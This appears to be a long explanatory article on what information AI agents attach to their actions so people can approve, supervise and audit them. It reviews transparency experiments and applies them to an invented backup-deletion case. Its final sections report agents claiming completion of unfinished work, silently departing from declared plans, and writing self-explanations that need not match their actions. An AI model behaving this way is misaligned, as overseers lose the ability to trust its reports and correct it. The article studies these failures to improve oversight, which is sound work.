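# What AI agents should report with their actions so that people can delegate to them and oversee them

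## What is an action report, and who reads it?

An action report is structured information that an AI agent attaches to a step it takes in the outside world, such as deleting a file, sending a message or paying a bill. It states the goal the step serves, the stage of the task, the limits on how the agent may work, how sure the agent is, and what damage could follow. People need this information because they remain responsible for a task after they delegate it. They supervise the agent's decisions, sometimes hundreds of them, instead of making each one themselves, and they can seldom judge a step from the action alone. Engineers have proposed several formats for recording this information.

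### The agent, the software around it and the people

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change things outside it. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves any action to the person who asked, an agent works in a loop in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's policy before it tries again.

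The language model at the centre of an agent cannot do any of this alone, because it only produces text. It can write a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that other code then runs the operation and returns the result to the model. That code belongs to the *runtime*, the software around the model that passes on its tool calls, enforces permissions and keeps the log. Many engineers call this layer the harness, which Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines as the infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action. Because every call goes through the runtime, the runtime can hold a call back and can require the agent to send an explanation with it. An *action* is one step that reads or changes something outside the model, usually one tool call.

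The *principal* is the person or organisation that set the task and on whose behalf the agent acts. The *reviewer* is the person who checks an action before, during or after it happens. One person often fills both roles, but in a company different people tend to fill them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the party that grants the objective and the authority from the operator who approves or monitors on that party's behalf. It also distinguishes both from the people whom the action affects, who may have delegated nothing and may not know that an agent is at work.

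### One command on a file server

An invented case shows what a reviewer is up against. A company's file server is nearly full. The IT manager, who is the principal here, tells an agent to free space by deleting backups older than 90 days, and not to touch the legal department's folder. The agent lists some directories, checks some dates, and then proposes one command:

```
find /srv/backups -mindepth 2 -maxdepth 2 -type d -mtime +90 \
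  -not -path "/srv/backups/legal/*" -exec rm -rf {} +
```

The command deletes each department's backup folders last modified more than 90 days ago, except anything under "legal". It deletes all their contents too, without asking for confirmation or moving anything to a recycle bin. On the day in question, 412 folders match.

The tool call that carries this command adds very little to it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists a unique identifier, which lets the software match the result to the request later, and the name of the tool. Some coding tools also show the user a readable title for each call, a feature described in Agent Client Protocol's *Tool calls*. Here the title might be "Delete old backups". The runtime can execute the command with this information alone, but the administrator on duty needs much more to review it.

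The command doesn't include the number 412, so a reviewer who reads only its text cannot tell whether it will remove three folders or three thousand. It also omits the manager's instruction, so a reviewer who did not write that instruction cannot compare the two. Even a well-formed command can be wrong. Zhu and Cai point out that the arguments of a structured call can be valid in form but mistaken in meaning, and that a call can succeed technically and still violate a preference the user never stated. Here, the modification date could cause such an error. Some copying programs give a copied folder the original's date, so a backup made last night of a folder unchanged since the spring may look half a year old, and the command would delete it.

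*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar danger with a coding agent that tidies up at the end of a session and risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. Such a step is easy to approve without checking, partly because tidying up is sensible.

A careful administrator would therefore ask the agent five questions before letting the command run. The right-hand column gives rough answers that an action report might contain.

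| Item | The reviewer's question | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Why delete these folders? | To free space on the file server, as the IT manager asked |
| Phase | Is the agent still finding out what is there, or has it finished? | Executing, after a check of folder names and dates |
| Constraints | Which limits does the agent think it has to respect? | Only backups older than 90 days; nothing in the legal department's folder |
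| Confidence | How sure is the agent, and of what? | 90% that all 412 folders hold backups older than 90 days |
| Harm scope | What would the company lose if the agent is wrong, and could anyone restore it? | Up to 412 backups from other departments; no undo on this server |

*Phase* is the stage of the task at which an action falls, such as investigating, planning, executing or checking. A *constraint* is a limit on how the agent may do the task, set by an instruction, a permission, a budget or a law. *Confidence* is the probability the agent gives to a stated proposition about its action. *Harm scope* covers what the action could damage, how widely, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives deleting a database as a typical irreversible task, which calls for stricter control than drafting an email.

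The administrator can learn something useful even from these rough entries. The agent checked only names and dates, so it did not open the folders. Its 90% confidence is about the backups' age, not whether anyone still needs them. A 200-day-old backup can be the only surviving copy of something, so the administrator now knows to ask whether any of these are.

### How it differs from a log, reasoning, a permission and a summary

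Agents already produce a lot of text and data, and some of it resembles an action report.

The log is the record most similar to an action report. Liu recommends that the runtime save the whole run in order, meaning the model's responses, its tool calls and their results, so that engineers can debug it and auditors can examine it later. For the file server, the log would contain the command, the time and the fact that the command finished without an error. It would not contain the agent's purpose or the limits the agent thought it was under, unless somebody had arranged for the agent to state them. An action report can be an entry in the log, but it has to exist before the command runs, while most of a log is recorded as events happen.

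The model's reasoning text does cover the purpose of its actions. Many models write out intermediate steps while they work, and many products show some of this text to the user. But the text follows the course of the work and has no fixed structure. A page of it might mention the legal department briefly in the third paragraph and then discuss only disk quotas. The reasoning shown to the user may also be incomplete, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions. An action report puts each item in a set place, so a person can find it quickly and a program can check that it is present.

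A permission goes from a person to an agent, the opposite direction from an action report. For example, a user of Anthropic's desktop product can mark a kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. The agent on the file server may well have permission to delete anything under the backup directory, but that doesn't establish whether it should delete these 412 folders. Sato (2026) describes a similar gap in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, a draft proposal by one engineer, and writes that access credentials establish what an agent may do, but not why it believes it should do it now.

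An agent may also write a summary when it has finished. "I removed old backups and freed two terabytes" may be true even if the finance department lost a folder it needed. The summary covers the whole task in a few lines, and the agent writes it after the deletion is over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people also have to assess an agent's work while it is running. Action reports support that assessment because each one describes a single step and accompanies it.

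### Before, during and after

People can read an action report at three different times, and they need different things from it at each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that nobody can approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so it combines approval at chosen points with monitoring during the run, review in batches and oversight with the help of other AI systems.

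*Approval beforehand* is the only one of the three that can prevent the deletion. The runtime holds the command, passes the decision to a person (*escalation*) and waits. The administrator has to answer yes, no, or "yes, but leave out finance", probably within a minute or two and between other jobs. The report should therefore be short but include the facts that could change the answer: how many folders there are, whose they are, and whether another copy exists. It must also describe what the command will do when it runs. If the administrator approves the command on Friday and the runtime executes it on Monday, the command will also delete folders that passed the 90-day mark over the weekend. A fixed list of 412 folder names would prevent this.

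People can also approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic's coding product has a mode in which the agent lists its intended steps, and the user edits and approves them before the agent acts. This spares users a long series of prompts, which Anthropic concedes they sometimes tune out. But a plan can leave out important details. Someone who approves "delete backups older than 90 days" as a step in a plan doesn't see that the command selects files by modification date. Zhu and Cai warn that approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. They add that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible has merely notified the person, who no longer has any control.

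*Supervision during the run* suits a reader who watches many actions go by and steps in only when something looks wrong. Suppose the agent makes 60 calls that list directories and then one that deletes. In a scrolling display, all 61 look much alike. Zhu and Cai also describe an operator who sees every tool call and misses the one that matters among hundreds. A supervisor has little use for 61 full reports and needs a signal when something changes, especially when the agent moves from investigating to executing, or when an action could do far more harm than the ones before it. The supervisor also needs a working way to stop the agent and enough time to use it, since a command like this one may delete most of the folders before anyone has finished reading its title.

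*Review afterwards* is often done by someone who was not present when the agent acted. Three weeks later, the finance department asks for a backup from June, and it is gone. An auditor or the head of finance may investigate, though neither set the task or approved the command. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists questions that a reader should be able to answer about a consequential action. They include who delegated it and when that authority expired, which call caused the consequence and what data it affected, what evidence connects the request to the result, who checked it and how independent they were, and who may challenge it and what remedy is available.

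Length matters much less to this reader than to the administrator with two minutes to spare. Completeness and the date of each statement matter more. The investigator wants the report as it stood when the command ran, before anyone knew that the June backup would be missed. The investigator also needs the list of folder names, because the deleted folders are no longer on the disk to inspect. Sun and colleagues point out that the evidence about an agent's decisions is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. A report that refers to the relevant entries saves the investigator much of the search.

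### Declared and derived fields

All three readers need to know where an entry comes from. A *declared field* is a part of the report whose value is the agent's own statement. In the file-server case, the 90% confidence is declared, so the reviewer has only the agent's word for it. A *derived field* is a part whose value the runtime or another system works out without relying on the agent's word. The number of folders can be derived. The runtime runs the part of the command that selects folders, without the part that deletes them, and counts 412.

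Whether a number is a declaration depends on who fills in the field. If the agent types "412" into its report, that is a declaration, even if it is correct. In Sato's draft, the agent reports its own confidence value, and the enforcing software does not verify it. But the software must use its own log to count how many times it has already refused the same request, and may not accept a figure from the agent. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking the agent for its status and inferring progress from its effects, such as changes in a shared file system. They note that watching the effects can be less precise, and that it works less well where the observer cannot see everything the agent touches.

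Reviewers need to tell the fields the runtime derives from the fields the agent writes, because researchers have serious doubts about how far to believe an agent's account of itself, and those doubts apply to the fields the agent writes. Derived fields still need to be read. The count of 412 is accurate, but the runtime took the selection rule from the agent's own command, so if modification dates are the wrong test, it counted the wrong folders. There are also items the runtime can't derive. It can copy the manager's instruction word for word and put it next to the command, but the claim that the command is a good way to carry out that instruction still comes from the agent.

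## Do people oversee machines better when they are told more?

People usually make better decisions about a machine's recommendations when they can see more of its goals, reasons and predictions, and the extra reading seldom takes much effort. They improve largely by accepting more good recommendations, but they do not reliably reject more of the bad ones. Most of the experiments behind these findings used simulated military vehicles rather than agents that edit files or write code, so some results apply to action reports better than others.

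### Two earlier lists of what a machine should report

Researchers call a machine's openness about its goals, reasoning and plans *transparency*. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a model of transparency for the US Army Research Laboratory that many later experimenters have used to design their displays. The model draws on a theory of *situation awareness*, which is a person's knowledge of what is going on in a changing environment. In that theory, a person first notices the basic facts, then understands what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. Each of the model's three levels lists what a machine should supply to support one of these steps.

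Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes. In the file server example from the previous section, Level 1 would be the proposal to delete 412 backup folders to free space.

Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered while planning. The administrator would learn that the agent judged each backup's age by its modification date and left out the legal department's folder, and could correct either choice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model, describes an agent that plans around three constraints. An operator who has read an intelligence report may know that one of them no longer matters, and can tell the agent to ignore it. If the agent didn't show its constraints, the operator might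 never notice that the plan was worse than it had to be.

Level 3 covers the consequences the agent predicts, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions. Here the administrator would read the agent's estimates of how much space the deletion will free and how likely it is that every folder is old enough.

A display does not need all three levels. Chen and colleagues point out that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning. The administrator with two minutes to spare is in much the same position.

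A year earlier, *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, had proposed a broader list for robots. Lyons wanted people to know why a robot was built and what general rules govern its conduct, including whether it could ever override a human order (the *intentional model*). They should also know its current task, goal, progress, capabilities and mistakes (the *task model*), how it reaches decisions (the *analytical model*), and what information it has about the terrain, the weather, any threats and the time available (the *environment model*). Lyons added that a robot should show what information it has about the people it works with, including who is responsible for which task, how much autonomy the robot currently has, and whether its human partner is overloaded or tired.

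One of his examples shows why reporting a phase is useful. A search-and-rescue robot travels to a site, searches for victims, checks them for signs of life, alerts the emergency services and returns to base. If it hovers over one spot for a long time, an operator who knows it is checking a victim will leave it alone, but one who believes it is returning to base will suspect a fault. Because the robot behaves identically in both cases, the operator needs to know the phase to interpret the hovering correctly.

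| Item in an action report | Closest part of the Chen model | Closest part of Lyons's list |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Level 1: goals and intentions | Task model: the robot's goal at a given time |
| Phase | Level 1: current state | Task model: the robot's place in a sequence of steps |
| Constraints | Level 2: constraints considered in planning | Environment model: terrain, weather, threats and time |
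| Confidence | Level 3: chance of success, and uncertainty | Task model: reliability under particular conditions |
| Harm scope | Level 3: predicted consequences | No close match |

The last row fits least well. Neither list has an entry for whether anyone could undo the damage, which is what the administrator most needs to know before a deletion. The constraints also differ, because Lyons was thinking mainly of limits imposed by a robot's surroundings, such as mountains that weaken its sensors, whereas a manager set the file-server agent's limits.

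Chen and colleagues also predicted how transparency would affect people. They expected workload to rise, because an operator has more to read. They hoped for *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable the machine is. They did not expect trust to rise as such, since an operator who learns that a machine is unreliable ought to trust it less. An operator with calibrated trust accepts the machine's correct suggestions and rejects its incorrect ones. The two possible mistakes are *misuse*, accepting an incorrect suggestion, and *disuse*, rejecting a correct one.

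### Accuracy, effort and speed

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) is the best-known test of the model. College students played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each student worked through eight missions with a level 1 display, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with predictions and uncertainty added as well. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because it had not used outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The students had this information, so they could catch the error by checking the plan against it.

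Stowers and colleagues repeated this experiment with a slightly different screen, and separated uncertainty from the other predictions to see what it contributed. Decisions were again most accurate with the fullest display, which here included uncertainty.

A group at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of experiments with a similar task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes one in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. For each mission they chose between two vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could detect the vehicle. A program called the Recommender proposed one of the two and was correct 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the screen showed only how the Recommender ranked the three criteria. In the other half, it also showed which environmental factors,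 such as rain, the Recommender had taken into account and how each had changed its figures. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Gegoff and colleagues, compared medium with high transparency in the same type of task.

| Experiment | Accuracy with more information | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Higher | No increase | No increase |
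| Stowers and colleagues | Higher | No increase | Longer |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Higher | Lower | Shorter for correct decisions |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) | Higher | Lower | Shorter |

These four experiments do not support the prediction about workload. People never found the task harder with more information on the screen, and in two experiments they found it easier, presumably because the machine had already done calculations they would otherwise have done themselves. The results for response time vary more. Gegoff and colleagues think their participants were quick because the display used icons and graphs, while other studies have mostly used text. Participants took longer in the study by Stowers and colleagues, which put most of the added information in a separate area with text and a sliding scale. An action report is mostly text, so the slower result is probably the better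 guide to how long reviewers will take.

Not every experiment finds a gain. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two more studies with the vehicle task, and the fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. When they pooled all their group's results with this task, fuller displays improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. Rajabiyazdi, working at the University of Toronto, combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. An average over ten studies with different tasks and displays can easily hide an effect that appears in some of them, so this result doesn't show that the effect is zero. But nobody should expect a display to help just because it contains more, and the pooled result from Tatasciore's group in Western Australia covers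 only one task and one style of display.

Some experimenters measured understanding instead of decisions. In one project covered by the 2018 review, people watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried a squad's supplies. When the display included the robot's predictions, people understood its reasons better and were better able to say what it would do next. The effect on understanding was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores.

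Most of these participants were students with no experience of the job they were simulating. Professionals have taken part less often, but Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 ship's navigators for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* and asked them to interpret information from a system that steers a vessel away from collisions. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance in this setting but none on mental workload. The workload result agrees with the student experiments, and workload was the point on which Chen and colleagues had been most pessimistic.

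The benefit also depends on who is reading. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that the fuller display made decisions more accurate only for participants who scored higher on a measure of attention. A company that adds five fields to every approval request may therefore help only some of its reviewers.

### The wrong recommendations that people still accept

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, because it gives the same credit for approving a harmless action as for stopping a harmful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A reviewer without any explanations approves 64 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, which makes 74 correct decisions. With explanations, the same reviewer approves 76 of the right ones and still rejects 10 of the wrong ones, which makes 86. The reviewer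 has become more accurate and wastes less of the agent's work, but the company suffers the same ten bad actions as before. (A reviewer who approved everything without reading would score 80.)

Several experiments have had similar results. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two earlier studies by the Western Australian group, people who saw more got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, mostly because they accepted correct advice more often. They also became more inclined to agree with the machine in general. Gegoff and colleagues found no overall change in how often people rejected wrong advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, participants with the more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at distinguishing it from correct advice.

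In contrast, Mercado and colleagues found that participants were best at both accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones when they had the fullest display. How often the machine failed may explain the difference. Mercado's agent was wrong in more than a third of the missions, so a participant who never disagreed with it would soon have noticed the mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues tested this more directly by telling participants before each block of missions how reliable the Recommender would be. Greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they expected an unreliable machine, but not when they expected a reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people who expected a reliable machine stopped examining the extra information closely.

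This supports the common objection to action reports that a fluent explanation makes people trust wrong actions as well as right ones, because it gives them a reason to stop checking. Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself *automation bias*, and an agent that explains itself well could strengthen it.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports the study that bears most directly on the objection. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Its messages came in three versions. In the shortest, RoboLeader only announced that it recommended a change. The second version added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third also gave the age of the information, for instance that the fog report was an hour old.

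In the first experiment, participants knew about their original route but had no information about the proposed one. The reason made them less complacent and improved their choices, without adding to their perceived workload. So explanations don't necessarily make people credulous. But when the message also gave the age of the report, the benefit disappeared, and people did about as badly as those who had received no reason. This is probably because an age of one hour is hard to interpret, and the message didn't help people judge whether the fog had lifted. Participants also reported more trust in the two versions that led to worse decisions, so a company that judges its approval screens by asking users whether they trust them may be misled.

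The second experiment gave participants information about both routes, and the results were more mixed. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when given reasons. Overall, reasons hurt their performance more than they helped anyone else's.

### Information that a person can check

Supporters of action reports can answer the objection by distinguishing information that a person can check from a rationale that only sounds convincing. If an agent writes that some backups are obsolete and safe to delete, the administrator can only judge whether this sounds plausible. But if the report lists each folder's modification date next to the date the backup program last wrote to it, the administrator can easily spot a folder with a modification date from the spring and a backup from last night, which is the case where the agent's command would do harm.

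The vehicle task from Western Australia shows how checkable information can expose a machine's mistakes. When the Recommender gave wrong advice in the 2025 studies, it had either overlooked a relevant factor or miscalculated its effect, and the fuller display made both kinds of mistake visible. If the Recommender had overlooked rain on one vehicle's route, the map showed a rain symbol on that route but the Recommender's graph did not. If it had miscalculated, the graph showed a figure that disagreed with the map. The experimenters also put such mistakes into some missions where the final advice was still correct, so participants had to work out whether a mistake mattered instead of rejecting every recommendation that contained one.

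In the 2024 experiment, about half of the participants (67 of the 131) also saw a label that described the Recommender as "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. They could not check this label against anything on the screen. They rejected more of the advice that carried the lower label, took longer over it and found it harder work. But they rejected more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice, and the label did not improve overall accuracy, whereas showing the Recommender's reasoning did. This comparison is rough, because each participant saw both levels of reasoning but only one group saw the label, and a comparison between groups is less likely to detect a small effect.

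Pilots have reacted to stated confidence in a similar way. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a decision aid for ice on the aircraft, with a graph of the aid's current confidence. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many of them said they simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, including when it was right. A confidence figure can help a reviewer decide when to look more carefully, if it bears some relation to whether the machine is right, but the reviewer also needs evidence to check.

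The evidence on displays of uncertainty is similarly mixed. Stowers and colleagues found that people made the most accurate decisions when the screen showed uncertainty. Yet *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two studies of supervised vehicles, warns that showing uncertainty may lower people's trust in an agent and make it seem less usable. According to *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose as the display showed more information but stopped rising once uncertainty was added. If the agent really is uncertain, lower trust may help a reviewer, so the risk of lowering trust gives designers little reason to hide uncertainty.

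The reply to the objection has a limit, because checkable information helps people only if they check it, and they are hard to persuade. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the experimenters told participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and examine the display carefully, but this did not improve their accuracy. In the 2025 studies, Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose between the short and the full display for each mission, reasoning that people who ask for information will read it. People chose the full display for 41% of the missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They did not choose the full display more often when the experimenters marked a mission as high-risk and made a mistake cost them more of their bonus.

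That last result suggests that if a designer shortens an approval request by putting the harm scope behind a "details" link, reviewers may not open it even when the stakes are high. Participants in these studies had only part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars at stake, and an administrator who might destroy a department's records could well be more careful. Still, it seems safer to put the facts that could change the decision where the reviewer will see them without asking.

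### From vehicles to office and coding work

Studies of people who oversee language-model agents are newer, and they tend to focus more on how much control users have than on what the agent reports. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., CHI 2025) had 248 participants use an agent as a daily assistant in a simulated environment, for six common tasks such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. The agent could work well when the plan was good and users took part in the execution where necessary. But plans that only seemed plausible easily led users to misplace their trust.

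A plausible plan resembles the persuasive rationale in the objection above. It describes what the agent intends and makes the intention look orderly, but it contains few facts the user could check against other information. The finding also fits Zhu and Cai's warning that approving a plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single call. Because He and colleagues varied the users' involvement and not the content of a report, we cannot tell from their study which additional field would have exposed the bad plans.

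The vehicle experiments remain the better evidence on that question, but they differ from office work in several ways. Participants chose between two options, one of which was always better, and the screen showed everything they needed to identify it. A person who reviews an agent's edit to a spreadsheet or a program usually sees one proposal and no alternative, and the fact that would reveal a mistake may be in an email that nobody has opened. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that, even in the laboratory, additional information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. An agent's proposed action can serve as such a recommendation, but a scrolling record of its activity gives the supervisor nothing definite to accept or reject.

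The machines in the laboratory also failed often and at a fixed rate. At 75% reliability, a participant in the 2024 experiment saw about 50 wrong recommendations in 200 missions. A reviewer of a good coding agent may approve harmless commands all week before a damaging one appears. Gegoff's results suggest that extra information helps least in these conditions. A reviewer tired of approval requests will presumably also do worse than a student in a session with regular breaks.

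In the 2025 studies, participants learned after every mission whether they and the Recommender had been right, so they could find out which parts of the display deserved attention. The administrator who approves the deletion on the file server gets no such feedback. The finance department discovers the missing backup three weeks later, and the administrator may never learn which entries in the report should have raised doubts.

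Another difference is that the experimenters programmed the displays to show the calculation that led to the recommendation. When the Recommender failed to account for the rain, its graph left out the rain too, so the display accurately showed the faulty calculation. A language model instead writes its explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that the text describes what produced the action. An agent that had missed the legal department's folder could still write that it had respected every limit. A reviewer of such an agent needs an equivalent of the map, which derived fields could supply.

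## How should an agent report its goal and its stage in the task?

An agent should describe its goal as a result someone can check, and report the instruction it received separately from its interpretation of that instruction. It should report its stage using one of a few fixed labels, which the runtime can often check against the log. Reports need the most care when a task seems to be over because, in recent tests, agents often claimed to have finished work they had not done.

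### Four meanings of "goal"

If an administrator asks why the agent wants to run a command, the question has four possible answers. The *task as given* is the principal's instruction, word for word. The *interpretation* is what the agent takes the instruction to mean. The *subgoal* is the part of the work the agent is doing now. The *reason for the action* is why this command should achieve the subgoal. The task as given is a derived field, while the other three are declared.

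The agent's interpretation of its instructions needs its own entry in the report because instructions seldom settle everything. The conceptual paper *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) points out that "notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. The agent has to pick one of these, and a report that only repeats the instruction doesn't show which one it picked.

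Agents often choose the wrong interpretation of a request. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used a language model to help identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, usually by settling on a plausible reading of a vague request. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling, when the developer wanted to move from page to page. If the agent had first stated its interpretation in one line, the developer could have corrected it before the agent wrote any code.

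On the file server, the agent's subgoal might be to delete every folder last modified more than 90 days ago. A recent backup can carry an old modification date, so a command that achieves this subgoal may also delete backups that the manager wanted to keep. An administrator who sees only the subgoal will find nothing wrong. If the report puts the task next to the subgoal, the administrator can see that the subgoal goes by when a folder was modified, while the task is about how old a backup is.

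### A result that someone can check

"Clean up the file server" is too vague a goal statement, because almost any deletion would fit it and nobody could tell when the agent had finished. A more useful statement is "Delete every backup made more than 90 days ago, outside the legal department's folder, and keep every newer one." The administrator can compare this with the backup program's records before the command runs, and the auditor can do the same three weeks later.

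Without the words "keep every newer one," the agent could meet the goal of freeing space by deleting last night's backups. That result would be checkable but wrong, so the statement should also name what the agent must keep.

Programmers of an older type of agent wrote the conditions for a goal's success and failure into the code. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) uses a language in which a goal has one condition of each kind. In its example, a drone that retrieves objects achieves its flight goal when it is at the destination, and fails to achieve it if a sensor or the engine breaks down.

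A language-model agent can state similar conditions in words. For an agent that rebooks a business trip, Armesto and Kolb suggest requiring that the new flight arrive before the meeting starts and be in the same cabin class unless someone approves a change. If the agent doesn't know when the meeting starts, it has to ask.

### Five phases

Five labels cover most work, and each one gives the reviewer something different to look for.

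| Phase | What the agent is doing | What a reviewer should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating | Finding out how things stand | Which facts the agent has confirmed, and which it only assumes |
| Planning | Choosing the steps | Whether the steps would complete the task, and which of them nobody could undo |
| Executing | Making the changes the task calls for | Whether the action follows the plan, and whether any question from the investigation is still open |
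| Checking | Comparing the result with the goal | Whether the check could have revealed a failure |
| Recovering | Responding to a failure | Whether the agent has confirmed the cause, and how long it has been trying |

Evidence on how agents fail supports asking several of these questions. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents using seven models from 2025. The most common cause of the decisive mistake, at 31%, was an assumption the agent had not verified. In the median failed run, the agent made the decisive mistake at step 7, but no visible sign of trouble appeared until about step 16. One agent tried to enter a project folder, took the lack of output as success, and built a website in the wrong place. A reviewer who waits for an error message will usually be too late, so it is better to look for unverified assumptions while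 the agent is still investigating.

Checks can also be worthless. In 28% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. On the file server, the agent might confirm after the deletion that all 412 folders are gone. That would show that the command worked, but not that it removed the right folders.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. Agents that failed to recover often kept repairing something that wasn't the cause of the problem. If an agent has spent a dozen steps on repairs, its supervisor should ask what evidence it has for its diagnosis.

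The runtime can often infer the phase without a report from the agent. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that sorts a coding agent's actions into finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, changing the code and validating the change. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses fixed rules to assign 13 finer labels, including separate labels for passing and failing tests. Such rules depend on programming conventions, so a travel-booking agent would need different ones. Planning is harder to detect in any field because an agent can plan without calling a tool.

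### Investigations that change things, loops and subagents

An investigation isn't always harmless, because a coding agent often has to create and run a new test file to find a bug. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, therefore classifies actions by their context. Creating a test file counts as locating the problem if the agent hasn't yet changed the program, and as validating the repair if it has.

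On the file server, the agent might delete a folder to see how much space that frees. The agent is still investigating, but it has removed the folder. The report should therefore give the phase and state separately whether the action changes anything. Otherwise, a supervisor who skims everything labelled "investigating" will miss the deletion. The runtime can often determine whether an action changes anything.

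Phases also repeat, so the current phase is a poor measure of progress. *From Plan to Action* describes a successful run in which the agent validated a repair, went back to handle some unusual cases, and validated it again. Its measure of whether an agent follows the planned order is based only on when each phase first appears, so going back doesn't lower the agent's score. Progress estimates should also be able to fall. In an example from Archibald and colleagues, progress drops from 75% to 40% when an action fails and the agent switches to a longer procedure.

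A supervisor should worry when an agent repeats itself without making progress. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports that coding agents often did this on difficult tasks, running the same searches or tests again. The repetition was hard to spot in raw transcripts, which averaged more than 35,000 lines, but much easier to see once the researchers had grouped the actions by phase. Detecting unproductive patterns early can also help the agent. In the 2025 study, Liu and colleagues used a monitor to warn the agent about them during the run, which improved the rate of successful repairs by 11.9% on average across 86 tasks that had repeatedly gone badly. A report should therefore include how many times the agent has entered its current phase and what it has learned since the last time.

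Some agents give parts of a task to other agents, called *subagents*. One subagent may be deleting the engineering department's backups while another is still examining finance's, so a single phase label would be wrong for one of them. Each subagent should report its own phase, with an identifier that links its work to the original task. If a supervisor's screen has room for only one label, it should show whichever current phase can do the most damage, which is executing in this example.

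### Progress reports and false claims of completion

A progress report covers a stretch of work instead of a single action. It should list what the agent has done, what it has not done and what it has changed from the plan, with evidence for each, such as a log entry, a list of files or a test result. The agent has to list unfinished work because readers tend to assume that a step nobody mentions went well.

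Changes to the plan need their own entry because agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then carry out the task. They counted a plan as kept if its steps appeared in the log in the right order, even with other steps in between. The share of runs that kept the plan ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on web tasks, and it was much lower for long plans. These were not the strongest models available. A departure may be sensible, but a person who approved the plan still needs to know about it, especially since the *Plan-Then-Execute* study found that users put misplaced trust in plausible plans.

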